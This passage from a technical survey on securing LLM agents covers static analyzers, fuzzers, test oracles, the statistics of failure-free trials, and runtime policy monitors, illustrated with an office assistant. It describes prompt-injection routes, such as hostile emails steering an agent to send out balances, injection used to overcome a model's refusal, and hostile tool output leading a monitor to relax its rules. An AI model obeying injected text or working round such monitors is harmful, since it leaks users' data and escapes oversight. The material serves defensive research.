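Many of the misses involved tools that the program connected at runtime, or code that developers wrote themselves instead of using the framework's features. An analyzer can also miss plugins if the program loads them from files that the analyzer never received. With a remote MCP server, the program's code may contain only a name and an address. The tool's code is on another machine, where its owner can change it without changing the program.

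### The same command in three tools

After an analyzer finds a tool that runs a command, it must still determine whether the model can influence that command. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command-running operation. The first puts an argument from the model into the command. The second also receives an argument but overwrites it with a constant before running the command. The third uses the model's argument but restricts it with an allowlist.

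A search for dangerous functions would report all three tools in the same way. Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, traces backward from the dangerous operation through the assignments before it. The trace reaches the model's argument in the first and third tools but stops at the constant in the second. AgentSecGraph also records the third tool's allowlist as a possible guard, but does not check whether the list is adequate.

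Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source repositories and found 23,866 candidate operations, places where a program does something that could matter for security, such as writing a file. The analyzer traced an input to 41.15 percent of them and found a possible guard for 12.88 percent. The results varied a lot by type of operation.

| Operation | Candidates | Input traced to it | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
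| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Accessing databases | 1,304 | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Sending messages or email | 164 | 42.7% | 19.5% |

Cui warns that the percentages in this table reflect the analyzer's rules and the way people wrote these programs, so they do not show that database access is safer than writing files. AgentSecGraph follows data only through nearby code, and less thoroughly in TypeScript and JavaScript than in Python. If the office assistant passed its SQL through several functions before running it, the analyzer could easily fail to trace it.

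The 41.15 percent also does not measure the share of operations that an agent can influence. AgentSecGraph traced an input to 9,821 candidates, but it recognized a framework feature, such as a tool decorator, for only 749 candidates in total. For at least 9,072 of the 9,821, it therefore found no framework feature connecting the operation to an agent. It recovered no explicit permission information for any candidate.

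Cui reproduced 22 behaviors from 13 repositories under controlled conditions to find out what such operations do in practice. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was pending disclosure. The other 20 were guarded, meaning protections or limits on how people use the program kept them from counting as vulnerabilities in the conditions tested.

This shows that a dangerous operation can work without being a vulnerability. One in 22 isn't an estimate of how often candidates turn out to be flaws, though, because Cui didn't choose the cases at random and used a panel of language models to help decide which candidates to inspect first. A guarded behavior could also become a vulnerability in an installation with different settings.

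### When a tool's description is incomplete

AgentSecGraph examines operations one at a time, but a reviewer also needs to know what each tool does as a whole. The reviewer can't rely on the tool's description, which the model uses to choose between tools, because nothing forces it to match the code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that returns a forecast as promised but also reads a file of credentials and sends its contents to an outside server.

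The analyzer ACaM works out a tool's capabilities from its code. It answers 19 standard questions about each component, such as whether it reads secrets, runs generated code or contacts outside services. Most answers are "yes", "no" or "unknown". Static analysis settles what it can, and a language model fills in answers that depend on what the code means, such as whether a condition on a user's role controls access. The language model can't change answers that static analysis has settled.

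ACaM then combines the answers across tools. In one example, a news tool stores its access token in memory shared with a second tool, which sends everything in that memory to a service for saving preferences. Each tool seems harmless on its own, but together they give the token to a service that doesn't need it.

Santra and colleagues labeled the correct answers for 24 agents by hand. ACaM had an average F1 score of 98.3 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for its static analysis alone. Language models without static analysis averaged 81.4 percent, even with the best setup for each agent. Static analysis thus accounts for most of the accuracy, and it requires no model calls. Fourteen of the agents were copies of the other ten with leaks added, so the test set is less varied than its size suggests.

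The researchers also ran ACaM on 43 real agents. It found 123 paths that could let an attacker run code or could expose secrets, and they confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. They built working exploits for ten findings. For those ten, this is much stronger evidence than AgentFlow's source-code review. Three of the exploits require an attacker who can already write files on the same machine. Two run the attacker's code while the agent is loading a file, before the model does anything, so those two flaws are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities.

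ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which a language model checked. Of these, 1,692 were for indirect prompt injection. The office assistant has such a path as soon as it can read email. A report of this path would be correct, but the company can't remove the path without removing the feature, so the reviewer should then check which tools the email could influence.

ACaM analyzes only Python, and it can't examine tools on remote servers whose code it doesn't have. It marks code it can't resolve as "unknown", which a reviewer should never read as "no". It can also miss a secret in a file whose path the program builds at runtime, because ACaM treats such files as non-secret by default.

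### Settings and credentials

A short entry in a configuration file can give an MCP server access to far more of the disk than it needs, without any change to the agent's Python code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads nine formats of MCP configuration as well as Python code. It looks for overly broad file access, missing authentication, servers from unverified sources and exposed passwords or keys.

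On the researchers' own benchmark of 42 flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10. Much of the gap comes from what the tools are designed to check. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations and twelve were exposed credentials, and Semgrep found only one of these 22. The benchmark shows that a general scanner cannot replace configuration checks, but it is weaker evidence of which tool analyzes code better. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would stop tracking the assistant's SQL at the first call to a helper function.

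Agent Audit did worse in an outside test by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), reported in *AgentLens*. They ran it on two widely used programs and counted only findings that they could validate. There were none in Langflow, which people use to build agents, and three in Aider, a coding agent. Many of the other warnings were false alarms, including some about dummy keys in test files. Lv and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but their result suggests that 40 out of 42 on a small benchmark may not carry over to large programs.

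Agent Audit can also connect to a running MCP server and list its tools without calling them. This partly fills the gap that remote servers leave in an inventory. But the reviewer gets the tools' names and descriptions, and a description can omit information the reviewer needs.

### Leaks between users

An application can also leak data without an attacker or a dangerous function. Suppose a manager asks the office assistant what a customer owes, and the assistant caches the answer. A trainee who isn't allowed to see balances then asks the same question and gets the cached answer.

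Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*, propose a way to find such leaks. Their analyzer, Access Flow Guard, tags each input with the user it came from and follows the tagged data through the program, treating a model's reply as tainted by everything in its prompt. For each reference *p* in the program, let *T*ᵤ(*p*) be the set of user *u*'s tagged objects that *p* might point to. The analyzer gives a warning if, for two different users *A* and *B*,

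*T*_A(*p*) ≠ ∅ and *T*_B(*p*) ≠ ∅

The manager's and the trainee's questions can both reach the same cache, so the analyzer would flag it.

The evidence so far comes from one small Rust program, for which Sen and Liu listed the users' inputs by hand. The prototype correctly reported three objects, but all three belong to the same cache. This shows that the idea can work, but not how many false alarms the prototype would raise in a real application. It doesn't yet consider access rules, so it would also warn about data that both users are allowed to see. It would probably also flag a cache that keeps a separate entry for each user, because both users' data would still be in one cache.

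### Reading the results

The tools differ in how they treat guards. AgentSecGraph records them, and ACaM records code that cleans up data but still treats the data as dangerous. AgentFlow's search, as Wang and colleagues define it, still reports a tool that needs approval. Agent Audit, by contrast, suppresses a finding inside a tool function when it recognizes a check. The check multiplies the finding's initial confidence score of 0.90 by 0.20, giving 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms.

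One recognized check tests only the type of value the program received. A hostile command is text, so it would pass a test for text. A weak check could therefore remove the warning that would have led the reviewer to examine it, unless something else raises the score. ACaM's approach gives the reviewer more to read but seems safer for a security review.

The reviewer has to read the guard's code to find out whether it checks the right argument and covers every route to the operation. The office assistant's contact list would pass an inventory check because it exists, but if the developers later add a function that sends payment reminders directly, those messages may bypass the list.

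An empty guard column is ambiguous. Cui compared AgentSecGraph's output for nine cases with five known facts about each, and the output contained 41 of the 45 facts. The four missing facts were confirmations that an operation had no guard, which the output could not record. A blank may therefore mean that the operation has no guard, that the analyzer missed the guard, or that the guard is somewhere else, such as in the database.

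The inventory also covers only the tools known when it was made. A reviewer can use it to support the claim that version 1.4 of the office assistant has no tool that runs code, if the claim also names the configuration and the MCP servers. If an administrator connects another server the next day, the version number stays the same but the claim may no longer be true. Agent Audit has a rule that detects when an MCP configuration differs from a saved baseline, so the reviewer would know to make a new inventory. The rule might not detect that the owner of an existing server had changed the code behind a tool but kept its name and description.

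## Fuzzing: searching for inputs that cause a failure

Static analysis can show that a model's reply might reach a dangerous function, but a reviewer has to run the program to find out whether an attacker can make that happen. *Fuzzing* automates this by generating many inputs, running the software on each one and checking for failures. The reviewer can then use any input that caused a failure to reproduce the problem.

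Fuzzing has worked very well for ordinary software. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Agents are harder to fuzz because their input is usually a sentence.

### Why altering bytes fails

A typical fuzzer starts with a valid input, called a *seed*, and alters a few bytes at random. If the altered input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. This works for an image decoder, where one changed byte can turn a normal picture width into an impossible one and crash the program.

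Suppose the input is instead an employee's question to the office assistant about a supplier's invoice. Changing a single bit can turn "invoice" into "inwoice". The model will probably treat this as a typo and do what it would have done anyway. Changing many bytes produces nonsense that the model can't act on. To make the assistant use a different tool, the fuzzer has to change the request, and random byte changes almost never produce a different request that makes sense.

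Newly reached code is also a poor measure of progress, because the assistant runs much the same code whether it looks up one balance or every balance, and whether it sends a message before or after checking the database. VeriGrey, a fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, therefore records the sequence of tool calls. It spends more time on an input that leads to a new tool, a new pair of consecutive tools or a new sequence. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it achieved 70.7 percent of the attackers' goals with this feedback and 59.6 percent without it.

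Recognizing a failure is also difficult. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but an assistant that mails a balance to the wrong customer keeps running normally.

Altering bytes is still a sensible way to test the ordinary code around the model, such as vLLM's tool-call parser, which must handle malformed text.

### AgentFuzz: working back from the sink

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe a fuzzer that writes its inputs in plain language and aims each one at a particular sink. AgentFuzz, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference, works in five steps:

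1. It finds the sinks. AgentFuzz uses CodeQL to search the agent's code for functions on a fixed list, which covers running code or commands, querying databases, filling in templates and making network requests. It then traces back through the functions that call each sink.
2. It writes a request suited to the tool. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so AgentFuzz gives the names along the path to an LLM, which infers the tool's purpose and writes a request that should make the agent use it. For the office assistant's query tool, this might be a question about what a supplier is owed.
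3. It runs the request and scores the result by how close the agent came to the sink.
4. It picks a request with a high score and revises it. If the agent chose the wrong tool, an LLM rewrites the request, using a record of earlier attempts. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the argument, a constraint solver works out a value that would satisfy the condition, and AgentFuzz puts it into the part of the request that supplied the argument.
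5. It confirms the flaw with an oracle at the sink. AgentFuzz adds a harmless test value to the request and monitors the dangerous function. If the value arrives in the code, query or address that the function is about to use, AgentFuzz reports a flaw.

The score in the third step combines meaning and distance:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*

*S* is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the functions leading to the sink. *x* is the number of steps in the program's control flow between the sink and the nearest point the run reached. *P* is a penalty that keeps AgentFuzz from getting stuck. It is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already selected this request, plus 0.1 for each time it has selected any request for the same path. Suppose a request is rated 8 and gets within two steps of the sink, and AgentFuzz has selected it once and requests for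 its path three times in total. Its score is 4 + 0.25 − 0.5, or 3.75.

The rating for meaning can add up to five points to a request's score, while the distance adds at most half a point, when the run stops one step short. The rating therefore decides most choices, and the results suggest that it should. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 with distance but no rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random. The starting requests mattered even more, since it found only 19 flaws when it started with general-purpose test prompts instead of requests written for each tool.

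#### Thirty-four confirmed flaws

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, using GPT-4o both in the agents and in the fuzzer. It found 828 sink locations and spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 flaws in 14 of the applications, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Thirteen allowed code injection, and ten let an attacker choose where the server sent network requests. The flaws had received 23 CVEs at the time of publication. (One passage gives 27, but the itemized list has 23.)

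The precision of 100 percent is an advantage over static analysis, because every report includes a request that reaches the sink. But a harmless test value reaching the sink doesn't prove that a harmful one would, since the model might refuse it. Liu and colleagues checked this separately and found that all 34 flaws were exploitable. Fourteen of them required prompt injection to overcome the model's refusal or the developers' instructions, and five required escaping a restricted environment for running code.

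Those fourteen cases show why an instruction to the model shouldn't count as a safeguard. The developers of Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent had told its model to reject requests that posed security risks, but AgentFuzz still found a code injection flaw that the researchers could exploit.

AgentFuzz sends its requests through the same web interface as a user. It would test what an employee could make the office assistant do, but wouldn't put anything in the inbox. A supplier's email might lead to the same tool call, but someone would have to test that separately.

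#### What AgentFuzz may have missed

AgentFuzz reported no flaw at 794 of the 828 locations. Checking all of them by hand would have taken too long, so Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of 83 and read the code. They judged that users couldn't control what reached the sink in 78 cases and that strict checks protected another four, but the remaining one was vulnerable.

The flaw that AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, a coding agent. Text from one request stayed in the agent's storage and reached the sink only during a second request in the same chat. AgentFuzz is designed to find only flaws that a single request can trigger.

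One flaw in 83 locations suggests about ten in 794, or roughly one for every two applications. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single flaw. The 95 percent interval runs from under one to about fifty, though the true number is at least one because the researchers found one.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a recall of 97.14 percent (34 of 35 flaws). They say that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith, an earlier static tool, together detected all 35. But AgentFuzz's 34 included all ten that LLMSmith detected, so the 35th is apparently the one from the sample of 83 locations that the researchers read. A flaw that both tools missed could be counted only if it was in that sample.

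The recall would be about 78 percent if about ten flaws remained, and about 40 percent if fifty remained. AgentFuzz is still useful at either figure, but a reviewer who relied on 97 percent would put far too much trust in a run that found nothing.

These estimates cover only the functions on AgentFuzz's list. The list has no function for writing files and none made for sending email, so the office assistant's message tool might not count as a sink. The sample also depends on people reading code correctly, and they may have missed a flaw for the same reason the fuzzer did.

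### ChainFuzzer: attacks that pass through several tools

Suppose the office assistant were given one tool that saves email attachments and another that evaluates formulas in saved spreadsheets. An attacker's text could then pass from an email into a file, and from there to a function that runs the text as a formula. A fuzzer that tested each tool separately might miss this route.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for such routes. The fuzzer finds tools whose inputs can reach a sink, then works back to other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a shared file or database. An LLM discards combinations of tools that no sensible task would use. The researchers checked a sample of 200 of the remaining chains and found that 183 were correct at every link.

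Getting an agent to follow a chain is difficult, because the model may pick another tool or fail to create a file that a later step needs. ChainFuzzer compares what the agent did with the intended chain, has an LLM repair the request, and tries again until the agent follows the chain in five consecutive runs. On the same sample, the agents followed the chain in 27.05 percent of runs with the original request and 95.45 percent after repairs. ChainFuzzer then adds test content, either to the user's request or to material that a tool reads, and uses a separate oracle for each type of sink.

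ChainFuzzer tested 20 open-source applications with 998 tools and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (82.74 percent) required more than one tool.

#### What counts as one flaw

ChainFuzzer's total of 365 vulnerabilities and AgentFuzz's 34 may not be comparable, because the two fuzzers seem to count different things. AgentFuzz tests each sink location separately and stops once it finds a vulnerability there, so it reports at most one per location. ChainFuzzer found only 199 tools containing a reachable sink, so its 365 can't be a count of vulnerable tools. Wu and colleagues call the 365 vulnerabilities "unique" without defining the word. They most likely count chains, of which ChainFuzzer could reliably run 2,213.

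If each chain of tool calls counts as a separate vulnerability, one mistake can be counted many times. Suppose an attacker can reach a dangerous tool directly and also through five other tools. Counting chains gives six vulnerabilities, while counting tools gives one, and the developer could remove all six by fixing the dangerous tool.

The share of vulnerabilities that involve more than one tool depends on the same choice. In this example, that share is five of six, or 83 percent, even though testing the dangerous tool alone would have found the problem. The figure of 82.74 percent therefore doesn't show that testing tools one at a time would miss most of the mistakes in the code.

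Some flaws do seem to need a chain. When Wu and colleagues turned off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities covering only three of the five types of sink. The size of the problem is unclear, but a list of the distinct places that need fixing would settle it.

The oracles also vary in strictness. For most types of sink, ChainFuzzer requires an observable effect, such as a change in a database query's result. For commands, which account for 121 of the 365 findings, the test content only has to influence what reaches the function. A tool designed to run its owner's commands would meet that condition while working as intended. Wu and colleagues report no CVEs, so it is unclear how many of the findings the developers would accept.

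The test content came from the user in 225 cases and from outside material, such as a web page, in the other 140. Those 140 are closest to the office assistant's problem.

### AgentDoS: running out of memory or disk space

An agent can also fail by storing so much data that it runs out of memory or disk space. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a fuzzer that searches for requests that cause this. AgentDoS first determines how long the agent keeps each piece of data, because this affects how an attacker could fill the space.

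AgentDoS plans its tests around how long an agent keeps data. If data disappears after one request, a single request would have to use up all the memory or disk space. Data kept until the chat ends can build up over several requests, and data the agent never deletes can build up over many chats. AgentDoS scores each request by how well it fits the intended function and how much memory or disk space it uses. Its oracle reports a flaw if the agent stops responding while running the operation under test.

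The limit of twenty tool calls in the office assistant's threat model wouldn't catch every such problem. If the inbox tool saved each attachment and never deleted it, every request could stay under the limit while the disk slowly filled up.

AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 applications that Luo and colleagues tested. Fifteen of the flaws had received CVEs, all of them in AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope, so the number of CVEs may depend as much on how particular projects handle reports as on the flaws. AutoGPT's developers have since limited file and folder sizes and made the program delete its working folder after each task.

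Whether the oracle reports a failure depends on the machine, since a larger server would take longer to fill. Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its developers hadn't specified a minimum. They also dismissed two sampled locations as impractical to attack. One of these would have taken more than 24 hours, compared with the 20 minutes AgentDoS spent on each location, but a patient attacker could easily spend a day on it.

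AgentDoS's reported recall of 94.7 percent has the same weakness as AgentFuzz's. Luo and colleagues found two missed flaws in a random sample of 103 locations, and added only those two to the 36 that AgentDoS had found when they calculated the total. AgentDoS had left about 2,000 locations unflagged, so at the sample's rate it would have missed nearly forty flaws, for a recall of about half. The 95 percent interval for the number missed runs from about five to more than 130.

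### Oracles for harms with no sink

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send one supplier its balance, and the assistant sends it to another supplier. Both are on the contact list, so the message tool works as its developers intended. No attacker's code reaches a dangerous function, and the program doesn't crash or slow down. To detect this failure, the oracle must compare the actual recipient with the intended one.

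In a test, the testers can know this because they set up the situation themselves. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, define a test case with three parts: a violation *g*, a starting state *s*₀ and a verifier *V*, which is a short program. Running the agent produces a record of its actions, τ, and a final state, *s*_T. The verdict is

*y* = *V*(τ, *s*_T)

where *y* is 1 if the violation happened and 0 if it didn't. For the office assistant, the starting state could be a database in which every supplier has a different balance. The verifier would then search the outgoing messages for a balance addressed to the wrong supplier.

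This verdict doesn't depend on the assistant's account of what it did, and an attack doesn't count as successful merely because the assistant read a hostile email. In Feng and colleagues' system, an LLM writes the verifier, which then stays fixed, so the same evidence always gives the same verdict. The verdict can still be wrong if the LLM wrote a verifier that defines the violation incorrectly.

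Testers have to collect evidence from wherever the harm would appear. *LITMUS* (2026) describes a test system that takes snapshots of the operating system before and after each test, which would reveal a file that the agent deleted while claiming to have refused. Snapshots of the accounts database wouldn't reveal the misdirected message, because looking up a balance doesn't change the database. The testers would also need a copy of the outgoing mail.

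#### When the rule needs judgment

A verifier that searches for exact balances would miss a paraphrased balance. *AgenTest* (2026) divides an organization's rules into those that a program can check and those that need a judgment about language. The program checks the arguments, state and order of tool calls. An LLM judges the rest and must support each verdict with quotations from the record of the run. If the quotations aren't in the record, the verdict stays undecided. This prevents invented quotations from settling a verdict, though the LLM could still quote a sentence correctly and misinterpret it.

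The judge in *ASEval* (2026) checks the whole record for specific actions that count as failures, and it gives a separate score for any other security problem. That score could reveal a harm that the testers hadn't thought to write a rule for, but a verdict on a vaguely defined harm is harder to check.

Sometimes testers don't know the correct result. An employee's request can have many acceptable replies, so comparing the assistant's reply with a single expected one would produce false alarms. For LLM software, *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends *metamorphic testing*, which compares several runs with one another. Testers of the office assistant might require that adding an unrelated email to the inbox doesn't change who receives the reply. They can detect a change without knowing the right recipient. But the test misses the error if the assistant picks the same wrong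 recipient both times.

Oracles can contain mistakes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) lists eight checks for them, including whether calling the oracle leaves the state it is judging unchanged, whether two calls give the same verdict, and whether the verdicts stay the same when the order of scoring changes. An oracle that always returned "no failure" would pass all three, so testers also need to try each oracle on a run they know contains the failure.

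### What passing tests prove

Three hundred trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1 percent, and the calculation behind that limit works for any number of trials. Let *p* be the chance that one trial fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

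(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 trials or more, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the limit. With only 20 trials, the limit is 13.9 percent, which *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives for one of its tests that had no failures.

The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *m* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If each malicious email has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A program this vulnerable could still pass 300 trials without a failure.

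| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success at 5 percent, testers need about 58 trials without a failure for every attempt they expect the attacker to make. This is practical if each trial takes seconds and the attacker gets ten attempts. It soon becomes impractical if anyone can email the assistant, because attackers can then make many more attempts.

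#### Trials that aren't independent

The calculation is also easy to misuse when tests are repeated. Suppose the testers write 30 hostile emails and run the assistant ten times on each. If the assistant responds the same way to each email every time, they have effectively run 30 trials, not 300, and the upper limit is 9.5 percent. AgentFuzz and AgentDoS both ran with the model's randomness set to the minimum, so repeating a request would have added little.

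Published results can make it hard to tell what *n* should be. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cites a report on Google's Gemini in which the model passes a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. With this scoring, neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts is a simple count of independent trials. A reported rate of "0%" without the number of trials is even less informative, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

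*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule determines what counts as harm, so the limit also applies only to failures the oracle can detect. If the oracle detects only half the misdirected balances, the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent after 300 clean trials. If it never detects a balance written in words, the trials set no limit on that kind of leak.

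#### Attackers don't choose at random

The most serious problem is that *p* is an average over the emails the testers chose. Suppose one wording in ten thousand always gets the assistant to mail out a balance. Testers who drew 300 wordings at random would have a 97 percent chance of missing it. Their upper limit of 1 percent would be correct for random wordings, but an attacker who found the right wording would succeed every time.

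Fuzzers are useful because they search for inputs that cause a failure the way an attacker would. For the same reason, a reviewer can't put the number of fuzzing runs into the formula. AgentFuzz chooses each new request based on earlier results, so its runs are neither independent nor random. A thousand runs without a failure therefore don't show that the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent.

A fuzzing run that finds no failures is better evidence of security when the search is more effective. The version of AgentFuzz with general-purpose starting prompts missed 15 flaws that the full version found in the same programs. A developer who used only the weaker version could have tested a vulnerable program and seen no warning.

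Repeated attempts don't always improve an attacker's chances. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) notes that a constant success rate is only an assumption, because an agent's memory and the attacker's progress can carry over from one attempt to the next. The assumption is also wrong for a guard with fixed rules, because if it blocks an input once, it will block that input every time.

Such a guard is easier to test because a tester can replace the model with fixed replies, as with the limit of twenty tool calls. The tester would learn more from trying that limit on every route by which the program can call a tool than from repeating the same test 300 times, which would add almost nothing.

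## Policy monitors: checking each action as it happens

The office assistant's limit of twenty tool calls is a simple rule for a policy monitor to apply, because the monitor only has to count the calls. The rule applies equally whether the twenty-first call results from a hostile email, a badly worded request or a new model version that behaves differently.

Monitoring therefore still works when a model generates part of the program's behavior at runtime. Nobody can list every email that might mislead the model. But a misled model can look up a balance or send a message only through the assistant's tools, and the monitor checks each call before the program carries it out.

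### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches one run of a program and can only stop it, and showed that it can enforce only *safety properties*. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, let *P* be the set of runs that the rule permits. If a run σ is outside *P*, it has a finite beginning τ for which

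τρ ∉ *P* for every continuation ρ

"Messages go only to listed contacts" is a safety property, because a single message to anyone else violates it permanently. "Every supplier eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could still come however long a supplier has waited. Stopping the assistant would only prevent that reply.

Rules about information are harder to monitor, because a single run often doesn't show whether the program leaks. The assistant in the earlier example sends reminders only to customers who owe more than $10,000, so each reminder reveals something about a balance. A second assistant also looks up each balance but reminds everyone, so its reminders reveal nothing about balances. Both assistants can produce the same run, so a monitor that checks only the run can't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires comparing the run with what the assistant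 would have done if the balance had been lower.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for their own monitor. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as no outside messages at all after the assistant has read a balance, but it then blocks the harmless reminders too.

### One rule as a state machine

One example of a rule is that the assistant may not send private data to an outside recipient after it has read untrusted content. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs a state made up of two variables. The variable *u* is 1 if the assistant has read untrusted content during the session, and *p* is 1 if it has read private data. Both start at 0.

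- Reading an email from outside the company sets *u* to 1.
- Querying the accounts sets *p* to 1.
- Sending a message leaves the state as it was. If the recipient is outside the company, the monitor refuses the message when *u* and *p* are both 1, and allows it otherwise.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write the manager a summary of a supplier's email and account. The email contains an instruction to send out other customers' balances, and the model follows it.

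| Tool call | State before (*u*, *p*) | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's email | (0, 0) | Allow | (1, 0) |
| Query the accounts | (1, 0) | Allow | (1, 1) |
| Send a summary to the manager | (1, 1) | Allow, because the manager is inside the company | (1, 1) |
| Send the balances to a supplier on the contact list | (1, 1) | Refuse | (1, 1) |

A check on each call alone would pass all four, because the assistant is supposed to read email and query the accounts, and both recipients are on the contact list. The last call might be identical to one an employee asked for in a session with no outside email. A rule based only on the call would have to allow both calls or refuse both.

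The state machine doesn't check whether the last message contains a balance, so after the second call it would block even a thank-you note to the supplier. It would also block the assistant's main job, because answering an email about an unpaid invoice means sending accounts data outside after reading untrusted text. To allow that reply and still stop the theft, a monitor needs a more detailed record or narrower rules.

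### Rules about the next call

Monitors published in 2025 and 2026 differ mostly in how much of the run they record. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language that mainly checks the action about to happen. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user.

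In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action by simulated robots and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. Results depend more on the rules than on the engine that enforces them. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robots, those rules caught 70.96 percent of the hazards. A triggered rule can also respond by having a language model reconsider the action, but a rule that relies on this response can't support a claim that the action will never happen.

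*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also checks one call at a time, but its rules can change during a run. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the monitor blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For the office assistant, these might allow only a search for the supplier's email. Once the assistant has read the email, the language model can propose an update, such as permission to look up an invoice mentioned in the email.

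A hostile email could influence that proposal, so a solver (a program that decides logical questions) compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, Progent applies an update from *P* to *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. For this guarantee to hold, an update that swaps one permission for another must count as an expansion.

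Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver identifies every expansion, but this only partly answers the objection, because whoever approves expansions must still recognize the bad ones. A developer can also configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically. Monotonic confinement also does not limit what the starting rules allow. If they let the assistant query any balance and write to any supplier, a hostile email can cause it to misuse both permissions without needing a new one.

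### Rules about order

A shop's customer service agent should identify a customer before it looks up their order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which can enforce such a rule because it records every tool call with its arguments and result. The paper's version of the rule also requires the order to belong to the identified customer, which Agent-C checks against the shop's data.

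When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. This test applies Schneider's definition, under which a run has broken a safety property when no continuation can repair it. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it still follows them after any tool call that Agent-C allows.

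Agent-C's language also has rules of the form "after opening a file, close it". No single call can break such a rule, because the agent could always close the file later. If the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but can't make the model close it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the customer service tasks of τ-bench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the retail agent, Agent-C raised the share of ordinary tasks completed within the rules from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. In 17 further retail tasks, a user tried to get the agent to break a rule. The agent did the intended harm in 29.4 percent of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

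The number of completed tasks rose partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. If an unprotected agent solved the customer's problem by breaking a rule, the task doesn't count as completed.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, using the open model Qwen3-32B. On ordinary retail tasks, the agent followed the rules every time with Agent-C and 84.1 percent of the time with AgentSpec. It completed 53.3 percent of these tasks with Agent-C and 37.4 percent with AgentSpec. On airline tasks, it completed slightly more with AgentSpec, 38.7 percent compared with 35.8. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so the gaps reflect both what AgentSpec can do and how well they used it. Agent-C was slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with neither.

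### Rules about where data came from

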